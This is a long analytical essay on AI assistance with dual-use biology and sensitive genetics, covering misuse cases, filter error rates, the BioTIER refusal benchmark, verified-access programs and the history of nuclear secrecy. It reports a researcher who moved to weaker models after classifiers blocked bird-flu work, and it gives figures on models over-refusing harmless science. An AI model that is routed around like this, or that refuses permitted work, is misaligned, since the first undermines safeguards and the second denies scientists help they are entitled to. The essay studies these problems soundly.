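Analyzing genetic data used to require training in statistics, but a coding agent can now do much of the work for someone who has none. The results can easily mislead. Geneticists often use the example of a study that searches the population of San Francisco for genes linked to eating with chopsticks. It would find some, even though they have no effect on chopstick use, because certain variants are more common among people of East Asian descent, who are more likely to have grown up using chopsticks. Groups that differ in ancestry may also differ in schooling, wealth and how other people treat them, so a careless study of test scores can go wrong in the same way.

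AI makes such studies easier to both produce and expose. A user could have an agent run a hundred versions of an analysis, then publish the most striking result. A critic could use the same agent to repeat the work and show that the method also produces a spurious gene for using chopsticks. But if Kitcher is right that corrections have less influence than the original claims, making analysis easier for both sides will still leave the disadvantaged group worse off. The harm can also go beyond bad policy, as Hicks cites work showing that people have used human genetics research to try to justify white supremacist violence, including a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

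The 2023 consensus report suggests a reasonable standard for AI systems. All its authors recommended that scientists not conduct, fund or publish comparisons of racial, ethnic or ancestry groups on socially sensitive traits unless there is a compelling justification. They disagreed about whether a sound method is enough or the benefits must also outweigh the risks. At a minimum, the study must be able to separate the effects of genes from those of the environment.

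An AI system that applied this minimum would help the graduate student understand the published research, check other people's analyses and learn why public genetic data cannot yet answer the question. It would decline to write a paper claiming that the data had answered it. The student could examine and dispute that reason, and would have much less cause to suspect a cover-up than if the system refused to discuss the subject at all.

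## Can dangerous requests be told apart from ordinary science?

An AI system can find the flaw in the graduate student's plan by reading it, because public genetic data cannot answer that question for anyone. Requests about viruses and toxins are harder to judge. Two people can type the same words, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a weapon, so a company that wants to refuse only the second person needs information that isn't in the request.

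Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such requests in unusual detail, covering the bird flu case and four others. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published this kind of evidence about its own products. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

### Five cases

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and escape the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and no licensed drug treats it. The research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more harmful. Because chikungunya already circulates in nature, health officials would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.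 Anthropic looked further into the request partly because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, but Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the same research.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Like the 2011 ferret experiments, the work could help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain or help someone create one. Classifiers blocked this kind of research on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. They helped with study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic describes this help as mainly clerical. Study design seems more than clerical, but neither model could do biology at an expert's level.

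Another user asked for a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The project would look for viral genes that disable part of the host's defenses and test whether removing one makes the virus less harmful to mice. Someone who knows which genes do this could weaken a virus for a vaccine, or try to preserve or strengthen the genes' effect on the host's defenses. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was a weaker virus.

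The remaining cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalog of venom molecules from many animals and a system for designing new versions, in order to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The catalog also covered molecules that act on the same targets as paralyzing toxins, some of which are under international export controls. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research program, also largely for medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The same toxin can have both medical and weapons uses. Several countries tried to make a weapon of botulinum toxin, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

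The classifiers hardly interrupted either project. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from exploring new molecules. The company banned both researchers for using Claude from places it does not serve. If the researchers had done the same work in a supported country, Anthropic might never have noticed them.

### Why wording seldom shows intent

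Capable attackers hide their intent. Anthropic treats open talk of causing harm as a sign that a user is unsophisticated, because a more careful user would present the same work as medical research.

Some people may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program before defecting to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after a promotion. If one of the others had asked an AI system for help, even a perfect lie detector would not have exposed the weapons work, because the researcher would have been telling the truth as he understood it.

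Alarming words can also mislead. A history student who asks why Biopreparat was interested in anthrax uses the vocabulary of weapons but only wants to write an essay. A question about routine laboratory technique may contain no alarming words and yet be much more useful to an attacker.

The context of a request is usually more informative than its wording. The suspicious details were the military institute in the chikungunya case and the request for vagueness in the toxin case. But both could have innocent explanations, since armies develop vaccines for their soldiers and scientists hide unpublished results from rivals. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

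### A million requests

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose people send an AI system a million biology requests, of which ten come from someone planning an attack. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly stops only 1 percent of the harmless ones. The number of harmful requests it stops is:

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

The number of harmless requests it stops is:

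0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The filter therefore blocks more than 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how many people ask AI systems for help with an attack. The table shows how the result changes with a more precise filter or more attackers.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmless requests wrongly stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless stopped per harmful |
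|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |

The filter may be justified despite its poor ratio. Suppose each wrongful block wastes an hour of a scientist's time, for a total of 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. If one harmful answer in a million led to a pandemic that killed 10 million people, stopping 9.5 harmful answers would prevent 95 expected deaths, and the filter would clearly be worth having. If the chance were one in a billion, it would prevent only about a tenth of an expected death, and the decision would be close. Both calculations assume that the attacker cannot get the answer elsewhere.

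They also assume the blocks are spread evenly. If 200 virologists received all 10,000 blocks, each would lose 50 hours and would probably stop using the system.

Nearly everyone the filter flags is innocent, so a flag alone is a poor reason to ban a user or call the police. A second check would help a great deal. If an investigator who was as accurate as the filter but made different mistakes reviewed every flagged request, about nine harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. But an investigator who read only the same text would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check needs new information, such as the history of the account or the institution behind it.

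Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real product. Anthropic cut the number of harmless biology requests that Fable 5 reroutes by about 85 percent, but R&D World notes that the company published no absolute false-positive rate and did not say which requests it tested. The rate could have fallen from 20 percent to 3 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.15 percent.

### Sorting questions by topic

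A company can avoid guessing at intent by deciding which topics are too dangerous to discuss with any member of the public. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tests how well AI models make this judgment. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts for the test and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Almost nobody |
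| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | Everyone |

The specialists varied the tone and vocabulary of the prompts so that a model could not score well just by refusing any prompt with a word like "weaponization". The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. The models were supposed to answer 144 of the prompts and refuse the 398 in the first two tiers, because they had no evidence that the user was a verified scientist.

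Refusal rates for the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6 percent, for an open-weight model, to 96.4 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the 398 prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models. Even the four most cautious models often answered prompts on one hazardous topic, which the researchers do not name.

Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily guarded models, of which Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3 percent. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones, rather than biology in general. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Refusing conceptual questions probably does more harm than good, because students need the answers and an attacker would still have to turn them into a method.

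A model can refuse more hazardous prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its score on harmless prompts barely changed. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May. Over the same period, the refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 fell by 15 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

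A good score on BioTIER shows that a system recognizes dangerous topics, but not that it recognizes dangerous people. In the middle tier, a refusal counts as correct even though an honest virologist might well have sent the prompt. The percentages also do not apply to ordinary users, because almost three quarters of the prompts are hazardous. Marshall and colleagues did not grade the quality of the answers, so a model that gave useless instructions counted as just as permissive as one that gave good ones.

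### The autumn measurements

Companies keep adjusting their safeguards after they release a model, so SecureBio, which created BioTIER, now repeats the test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts on October 29, less than half the lowest score among the 52 earlier models. A week later it answered 56.7 percent of them and still refused about 99 percent of the hazardous prompts.

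Opus 5.5 therefore began to answer the equivalent of about 28 more harmless prompts with no measurable loss of safety, which suggests that refusing them had done very little to improve safety. It still refused more than four in ten harmless prompts. The share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent. Grok gained little in return, since it already answered about 97 percent of the harmless prompts.

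SecureBio traced both changes to filters outside the models. The safety tests a company published at launch may therefore not reflect its current safeguards.

### Verified access

Some requests in Anthropic's five cases, such as those about venoms, would probably belong in BioTIER's middle tier, where the right response depends on who is asking. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, because no filter can separate good uses from bad ones when the two look alike. Anthropic sells this kind of access, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Marshall and colleagues, who don't sell AI models, also recommend verified access for the middle tier.

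OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to a family of models for biologists. The Discovery level covers everyday work like reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research level is for more advanced work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which a limited set of approved organizations can use. To apply, an authorized member of the organization explains the intended research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start. Customers may use the models only for internal work and may not offer them to outsiders through a product.

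At first, only American business customers could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Organizations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply to a separate program, which requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also asks these customers to have a way to report misconduct, regularly review who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and name a person responsible for insider threats. If someone uses the customer's credentials in violation of the terms, the customer has to cover any resulting claims against OpenAI.

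Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand in 2025, checking whether their organizations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected their information before giving them models without the usual biology classifiers. Its current program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, began with a small number of American organizations. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says it developed the program with the US government and participants get safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay on. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos 5.2 for 30 days to monitor safety, which may worry a drug company with trade secrets. Anthropic is developing an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own systems.

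### What vetting adds

Vetting users provides some of the information that the wording of a request lacks. Suppose verified laboratories send half of the million requests but only one of the ten harmful ones. Turning off the company's filter for them would prevent about 5,000 wrongful blocks and probably let one harmful request through. Turning it off for a random half of users would prevent as many wrongful blocks but let about five harmful requests through.

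This advantage disappears if attackers pass the vetting as easily as everyone else. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, that impostors may fake an affiliation, and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intent. The one harmful request may also be the most dangerous of the ten, because it would come from a trained scientist, as the FBI believes the anthrax letters did.

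Anthropic's cases show another weakness of verified access, which is that it depends partly on which governments a company trusts. The bird flu researcher worked in what the company called a credible institutional context, and the venom and toxin projects belonged to state research programs. These scientists might have passed if judged only on their credentials and stated purposes. Where they worked was the clearest reason to disqualify them. It is reasonable to consider this when some governments probably have secret weapons programs, but doing so also excludes honest scientists who live under those governments.

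### Who is left out

Independent scientists and amateurs have the most difficulty. OpenAI's programs require an organization. Anthropic has spoken of vetting individuals too, but it currently describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organizations. A small laboratory may also find it hard to meet OpenAI's conditions for its general models, such as naming someone to watch for insider threats. This is easier for a university with a compliance office than for a three-person company, where one employee would have to watch the other two.

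Access also depends on location, even for people with good credentials. OpenAI has a special plan for academic laboratories, but only at American universities, so the scientist designing a Lassa vaccine could not use it unless the laboratory belonged to one. A laboratory elsewhere has to apply through an organization with a business agreement. Approval for one laboratory does not automatically cover the rest of its university.

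OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a partial remedy, in which the company pays for trusted developers of biological defenses to use GPT-Rosalind. Developers must still qualify for access. Companies could reach more people by accepting recommendations from local biosafety committees or national academies of sciences, which would know an independent researcher's work better than a company on another continent.

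### Releasing research data in tiers

Scientists have tried a similar arrangement for hazardous data. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a Microsoft-led study of AI-designed toxins in *Science*. Other researchers needed the study's data to check the results and improve the screening of DNA orders, but an attacker could use the same data to look for designs that the screening missed.

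The researchers published their main findings and gave the sensitive data and software to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Applicants have to explain who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, so an applicant with a modest need can be given just part of it. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running, and the rules allow wider release if the danger passes. Officials had no such service for the bird flu papers in 2012.

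Requests for data are easier to review than requests for access to an AI model, because the reviewers know exactly what the applicant will receive. An AI company that approves a laboratory cannot foresee the thousands of questions the laboratory's staff will ask. But the company can monitor how a customer uses its model and end access the same day, whereas IBBIS cannot take back a file that someone has copied.

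IBBIS also has no product to sell to the people it vets. AI companies vet their own customers, so they may be tempted to approve a large drug company quickly and leave an unknown scientist waiting. The companies could hand the vetting to a similar independent body, which would also let a laboratory apply once instead of separately to each company.

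## Does withholding help work when the knowledge is available elsewhere?

Vetting customers achieves little if someone who fails can get the same answer from another company's model. The scientist designing a Lassa vaccine did something similar for honest reasons, turning to DeepSeek after ChatGPT and Claude limited their help. Critics of AI refusals often conclude that refusing is futile.

### The futility argument

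One argument against withholding is that if people can already get an answer from papers, search engines or another AI system, a company that refuses to give it burdens honest users and stops no attackers. Researchers call the danger a model adds beyond such existing sources its *marginal risk*. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that they should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and other existing technology.

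The availability of knowledge elsewhere makes refusal ineffective only if the substitute is as good, as easy to use and as quick as the refused answer. For a novice, a paper in a library may be none of these. An attacker also has to find the substitute and correctly judge that it is reliable.

Even when those conditions hold, an honest virologist can use the substitute too, and loses almost nothing from a refusal if the substitute is as good as the AI's help. The argument that refusing burdens honest users without hindering attackers therefore works only if attackers can replace the lost help more easily than honest users can.

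Suppose help with some area of virology would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and save 300 lives, as in the most dangerous case considered earlier. The table shows how the effect of refusing depends on the shares of attackers and honest users who would find an equally good answer elsewhere.

| Attackers who find a substitute | Honest users who find a substitute | Deaths prevented per year | Lives lost per year | Better policy |
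|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 30 | Withhold |
| 90% | 50% | 100 | 150 | Help |
| 50% | 90% | 500 | 30 | Withhold |

The figures are invented, but they show that a good substitute makes the decision matter less without necessarily changing it. The decision changes when honest users have fewer alternatives than attackers. This could easily happen, since a hospital may forbid its staff to use foreign AI systems, while attackers face no such rule. Verified access has the opposite effect because it gives honest users an alternative that most attackers lack. The futility argument is therefore a better reason to make verified access easy to get than to abandon refusals.

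### Secret from the moment it exists

The United States has spent 80 years trying to withhold the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which Physics World quotes as including "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". Information normally becomes secret when officials classify it, but the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the law could be read as making weapons information "born secret", whoever produced it. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone from library books would be forbidden to share it.

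The government relied on this doctrine in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, had commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Morland pieced together the basic design of a hydrogen bomb in six months of reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. The magazine replied with the futility argument that the information was already public and that other countries had it or could get it.

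In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government, finding that some of the article's concepts were missing from the public literature. He added that even where the facts were public, recognizing the relevant ones and asking the right questions took skill. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s had overlooked a point that now seems elementary, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

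Warren also reasoned that if he wrongly allowed the article, he might contribute to a nuclear war. Wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake.

The information came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on hydrogen weapons on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September. The government dropped the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Parker (2009), in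 *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent.

The lawsuit delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. Government scientists complained at the time that the official court papers had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which readers could not otherwise have known.

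### Designing a bomb from public sources

More than a decade earlier, the government had secretly tested how much protection the secrecy gave. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked recent physics graduates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Two started in 1964, and a third joined the next year. All three received security clearances when they started, because the law would treat anything they designed as secret.

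By the end of 1966 they had designed a plutonium bomb. A weapons expert later told them that it would have exploded with about the same force as the Hiroshima bomb.

The experiment, which Livermore named the Nth Country Experiment, shows that a government could get a workable design from public sources, without spies. But the work took about three years, and when an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the project's editor, James Frank, suggested not. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, so their success does not show that Morland's subject, the hydrogen bomb, was as accessible from public sources.

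When the government released the reports decades later, it removed the list of public sources the physicists had used. Although anyone may read those sources, removing the list makes sense if most of the work was in finding the useful ones. An AI system can do that work very quickly.

### What secrecy bought

The design was also the cheaper part of a weapons program. The Livermore team's report estimated that the plants needed to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and roughly $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A country that had the design still had to build those plants, and other governments might detect them.

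In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein says that secrecy has rarely determined which countries got the bomb. Politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage usually explain successes and failures better. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but used it mainly to check and guide its own research. Wellerstein thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it may have made weapons programs slower or more expensive, which gave diplomats more time. He considers this argument reasonable but hard to prove.

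Secrecy also did political harm. Most Americans did not know how large the nuclear stockpile had become, and Wellerstein thinks this helped a very small number of people make decisions that affected hundreds of millions. Releasing any single technical fact would have done little for democracy, but thousands of secrets together discouraged people from discussing the subject at all. An AI company that refuses to help with a whole field could have a similar effect.

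Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect guide to other fields, because the scarcity of materials did so much to limit who could build a bomb. Wellerstein contrasts the bomb with a computer virus, which is a finished weapon once its code is written. Biology falls in between, because an attacker needs laboratory skills and equipment but nothing as expensive as a plutonium plant. Each piece of withheld knowledge may therefore matter more than it did for the bomb, and a leak would do more damage.

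### Asking another model

Unlike a library, another AI system may be a good substitute for one that refuses a question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about patient samples, but Claude Opus 5 and four Chinese open-weight models answered it. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded their answers in the September 2026 comparison on bede.im. Some models answered twice, with different settings for how much effort to spend.

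| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort | Cost of best answer | Time for best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% | $0.99 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% | $0.05 | 3.5 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% | $0.36 | 4.5 minutes |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 70% | Not available | $0.07 | 14 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested | $2.15 | 7.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested | $0.02 | None |

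At their best, three of the four open models matched or beat Opus 5, and DeepSeek did so in half the time for about a fortieth of the cost. But Opus 5 was not run at maximum effort, and only Kimi matched it at the same setting. Quick found all the answers highly accurate and distinguished them mainly by how well they handled conflicting sources.

The comparison relied on one prompt and one judge. It also used a harmless question, so the result mainly shows how the refusal affected an honest scientist, who lost a few minutes and a few cents. The gap between open and closed models might be much larger for a difficult question about a dangerous virus. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

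If refusals drive an attacker to an open model, companies also lose a chance to detect them. Anthropic learned of its five biological cases because the scientists used its own service, but nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer. This is a reason to let some suspicious but low-risk conversations continue under observation, though it doesn't justify giving the most dangerous answers, since the observer might act too late.

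### How long substitutes last

Any comparison with existing alternatives can quickly go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that testing a model at release does not establish how much harm it could do, because users may later train it further and weaken its safeguards. The comparison can also become circular if developers keep citing one another's releases to justify their own.

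The supply of open models depends partly on the Chinese government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts think stricter rules may be coming as Chinese models catch up with the best American ones. Such rules would affect only future models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

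### Removing knowledge from the training data

Open-weight developers could make their models worse substitutes by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several fairly small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to dual-use biology. Their filter flagged documents by keyword. In the milder version, a classifier also checked flagged documents in the final stage of training and put back those it judged harmless. The stricter version removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage.

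The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. On the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

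Filtering is limited because a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model. That is true of a simple fact, but less true of a technical paper that a novice would need help to understand. The model's ability to use information it is given could also help a company that keeps control of its model. The company could offer everyone a filtered model and let only verified scientists connect it to a library of dual-use research.

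Specialized biological models may be harder to protect. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Models trained without viral proteins kept about 99 percent of this improvement for other proteins but only 36 percent for viral ones. However, much of the loss was in one family of viruses, and further training restored the missing ability for less than $80 of computing time.

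Both studies suggest that filtering lasts longer when the missing material is hard to replace. Most data on viral proteins are public. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that experts spent over $200,000 creating the hazard-related text and tests, including those on biology, that studies like theirs rely on, so a good collection of truly dangerous text might be expensive to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They were somewhat encouraged that their models learned little about one viral family from data on others, because this means restricting a small part of the data could have a real effect.

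### Someone else will do it anyway

The futility argument also has a moral version. An AI company might accept that an answer is dangerous but argue that giving it is not wrong, because a competitor would give it anyway.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only the consequences matter, George should probably take the job. Williams objected that this ignores people's special responsibility for their own actions. Christopher Kutz later argued that people who knowingly take part in a wrong share responsibility for it even if their contribution made no difference. A getaway driver, for example, is still to blame if the gang had another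 driver available.

The complicity argument is convincing when a company can recognize what it is helping with. If a user asks for a working weapon recipe, the company should refuse even if an open model would supply one. The argument is much weaker for ordinary virology, where nearly everyone who asks is honest. A shop that sells kitchen knives is not complicit in a rare stabbing. Refusing all virologists would also burden other people to keep the company's conscience clear.

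Another reply, which does not depend on who is to blame, is that "someone else will do it" often means that someone will do it later or that fewer people will do it. The futility argument is common in debates about pausing research on advanced AI, where each country can say that the others would carry on. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally estimates that an international agreement making such research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10 percent of its previous level. Scher calls the figure speculative. Some research would be hard to stop, because about half of the new methods behind two well-known AI models took too little computing power to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which are easier to detect. A company's refusal carries no legal penalty, so it would deter far fewer people than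 a ban.

Even a short delay can be worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, while Maiwald and colleagues now put the gap at a few months. Suppose the gap is six months and a new closed model could give virology help that would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the company withholds that help until open models catch up, it prevents about 500 expected deaths. It also loses about 150 lives that the help would have saved in those months, unless verified scientists can still get it. The delay ends as soon as the least cautious capable developer decides to provide the help, an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

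The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. The six months the government gained in the *Progressive* case may have achieved nothing, since nobody was about to finish a defense against hydrogen bombs. But six months could be very valuable to a team testing a vaccine or a company improving its screening of DNA orders.

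## Who should decide which questions are closed?

Since one developer can end a delay that others are trying to maintain, it matters who has the authority to close a question and how many developers have to obey. Scientists, the public, governments and AI companies each have some claim to that authority.

### Scientists

The best-known case for leaving science to scientists is Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, imagines a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they divide up the pieces and work apart, few of each person's pieces will fit together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, everyone else can look for the next one. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could do. Scientists likewise choose their problems in response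 to one another's published results, and Polanyi thought no central authority could choose better.

In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to help identify neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The Society sent its recommendations to the universities a year later, and they had almost no effect.

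Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer research toward useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC program what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded about six months later.

That example also shows the main weakness in Polanyi's case. If scientists cannot foresee the uses of their work, they cannot foresee its dangers either. His list of what scientists look for in a contribution includes plausibility, accuracy, importance, interest and originality, but not whether it might hurt someone. His argument is about how science advances fastest, which is a different question from how much risk other people should bear.

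Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as Berg's group did in 1974 and the mirror-life group did 50 years later. But the organizers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting kept biological warfare off the agenda, and it is now one of the main reasons for restricting biology. Polanyi's argument also fits AI research poorly. He explicitly excluded work in industrial and government laboratories. Companies that keep their methods secret do much of the most advanced AI research, so researchers at different companies do not work in sight of one another.

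Polanyi accepted that society could close a field. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, citing the Soviet Union's long suppression of genetics. If he was right, a policy that tries to speed up vaccine research while slowing hazardous virology may damage both.

### The public

Philip Kitcher, who argued against some research on group differences, gives the public a much larger role. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* he describes *well-ordered science*, an ideal in which research follows the agenda that informed representatives of everyone affected would choose together. The imagined procedure has several steps:

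1. Representatives of different points of view learn from experts what each line of research has achieved and might achieve. They also learn what the other representatives need, and revise their own preferences accordingly.
2. They discuss which results they most want from science, and vote if they cannot agree.
3. Experts estimate how likely each possible project is to produce those results.
4. The representatives choose a budget and a set of projects, and rule out methods they consider immoral.
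5. They go through a similar process to decide how to use the results.

Kitcher uses such a meeting as a standard for judging real institutions, which do well if they reach roughly the decisions it would have reached. He does not propose holding one for all of science. He also rejects simply polling people about research they know nothing about, because he thinks that would let uninformed people make the decisions.

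The chief objection is that nobody knows what these ideal representatives would decide, so anyone can claim their support. Real advisory bodies also depend on the people they advise. Carnegie Council's 2002 review of Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* recounts his experience on a group that studied the ethics of the Human Genome Project. The National Institutes of Health denied the group funds, the group's chair resigned, and a promised replacement never appeared.

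Ordinary citizens can handle technical questions when they have time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA and appointed a panel of residents to study them. Most members had no training in biology. After months of hearings, they recommended that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council agreed.

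Members of a similar panel on weapons-related biology would have to learn a secret before they could give informed consent to keeping it, a problem that Cambridge did not face. A larger and more representative panel would be more likely to leak the secret. A small panel could hear the sensitive evidence in private and publish its conclusions, but everyone else would then have to trust it.

Scientists might reply that they have a right to do research, whatever a panel thinks. On the usual view, this right protects individual scientists from interference by government and society. The political scientists Mark Brown and David Guston examined the claim in 2009 and preferred an older, republican view of rights as part of membership in a political community. On this view, every citizen has a general right to inquire, but that right does not cover every kind of scientific research. Brown's later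 summary, *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, adds that even a valid right to research would not show that any particular project is worth pursuing. Citizens still have to debate which research deserves public support.

California's experience supports their view that such rights depend on politics. In 2004 its voters added a right to conduct stem cell research to the state constitution and approved billions of dollars to fund it. But voters can also repeal such a right, and people often want rights as protection from a majority. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted to ban human cloning even for medical research, although the bill never became law.

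In *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, Weinstein (2009) notes that the US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the Constitution protects scientific research. He suggests asking whether a restriction threatens a fundamental individual right. A ban on discussing evidence about a government's failures probably would, but a requirement to have a license to handle a dangerous virus probably would not.

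### The unilateralist's curse

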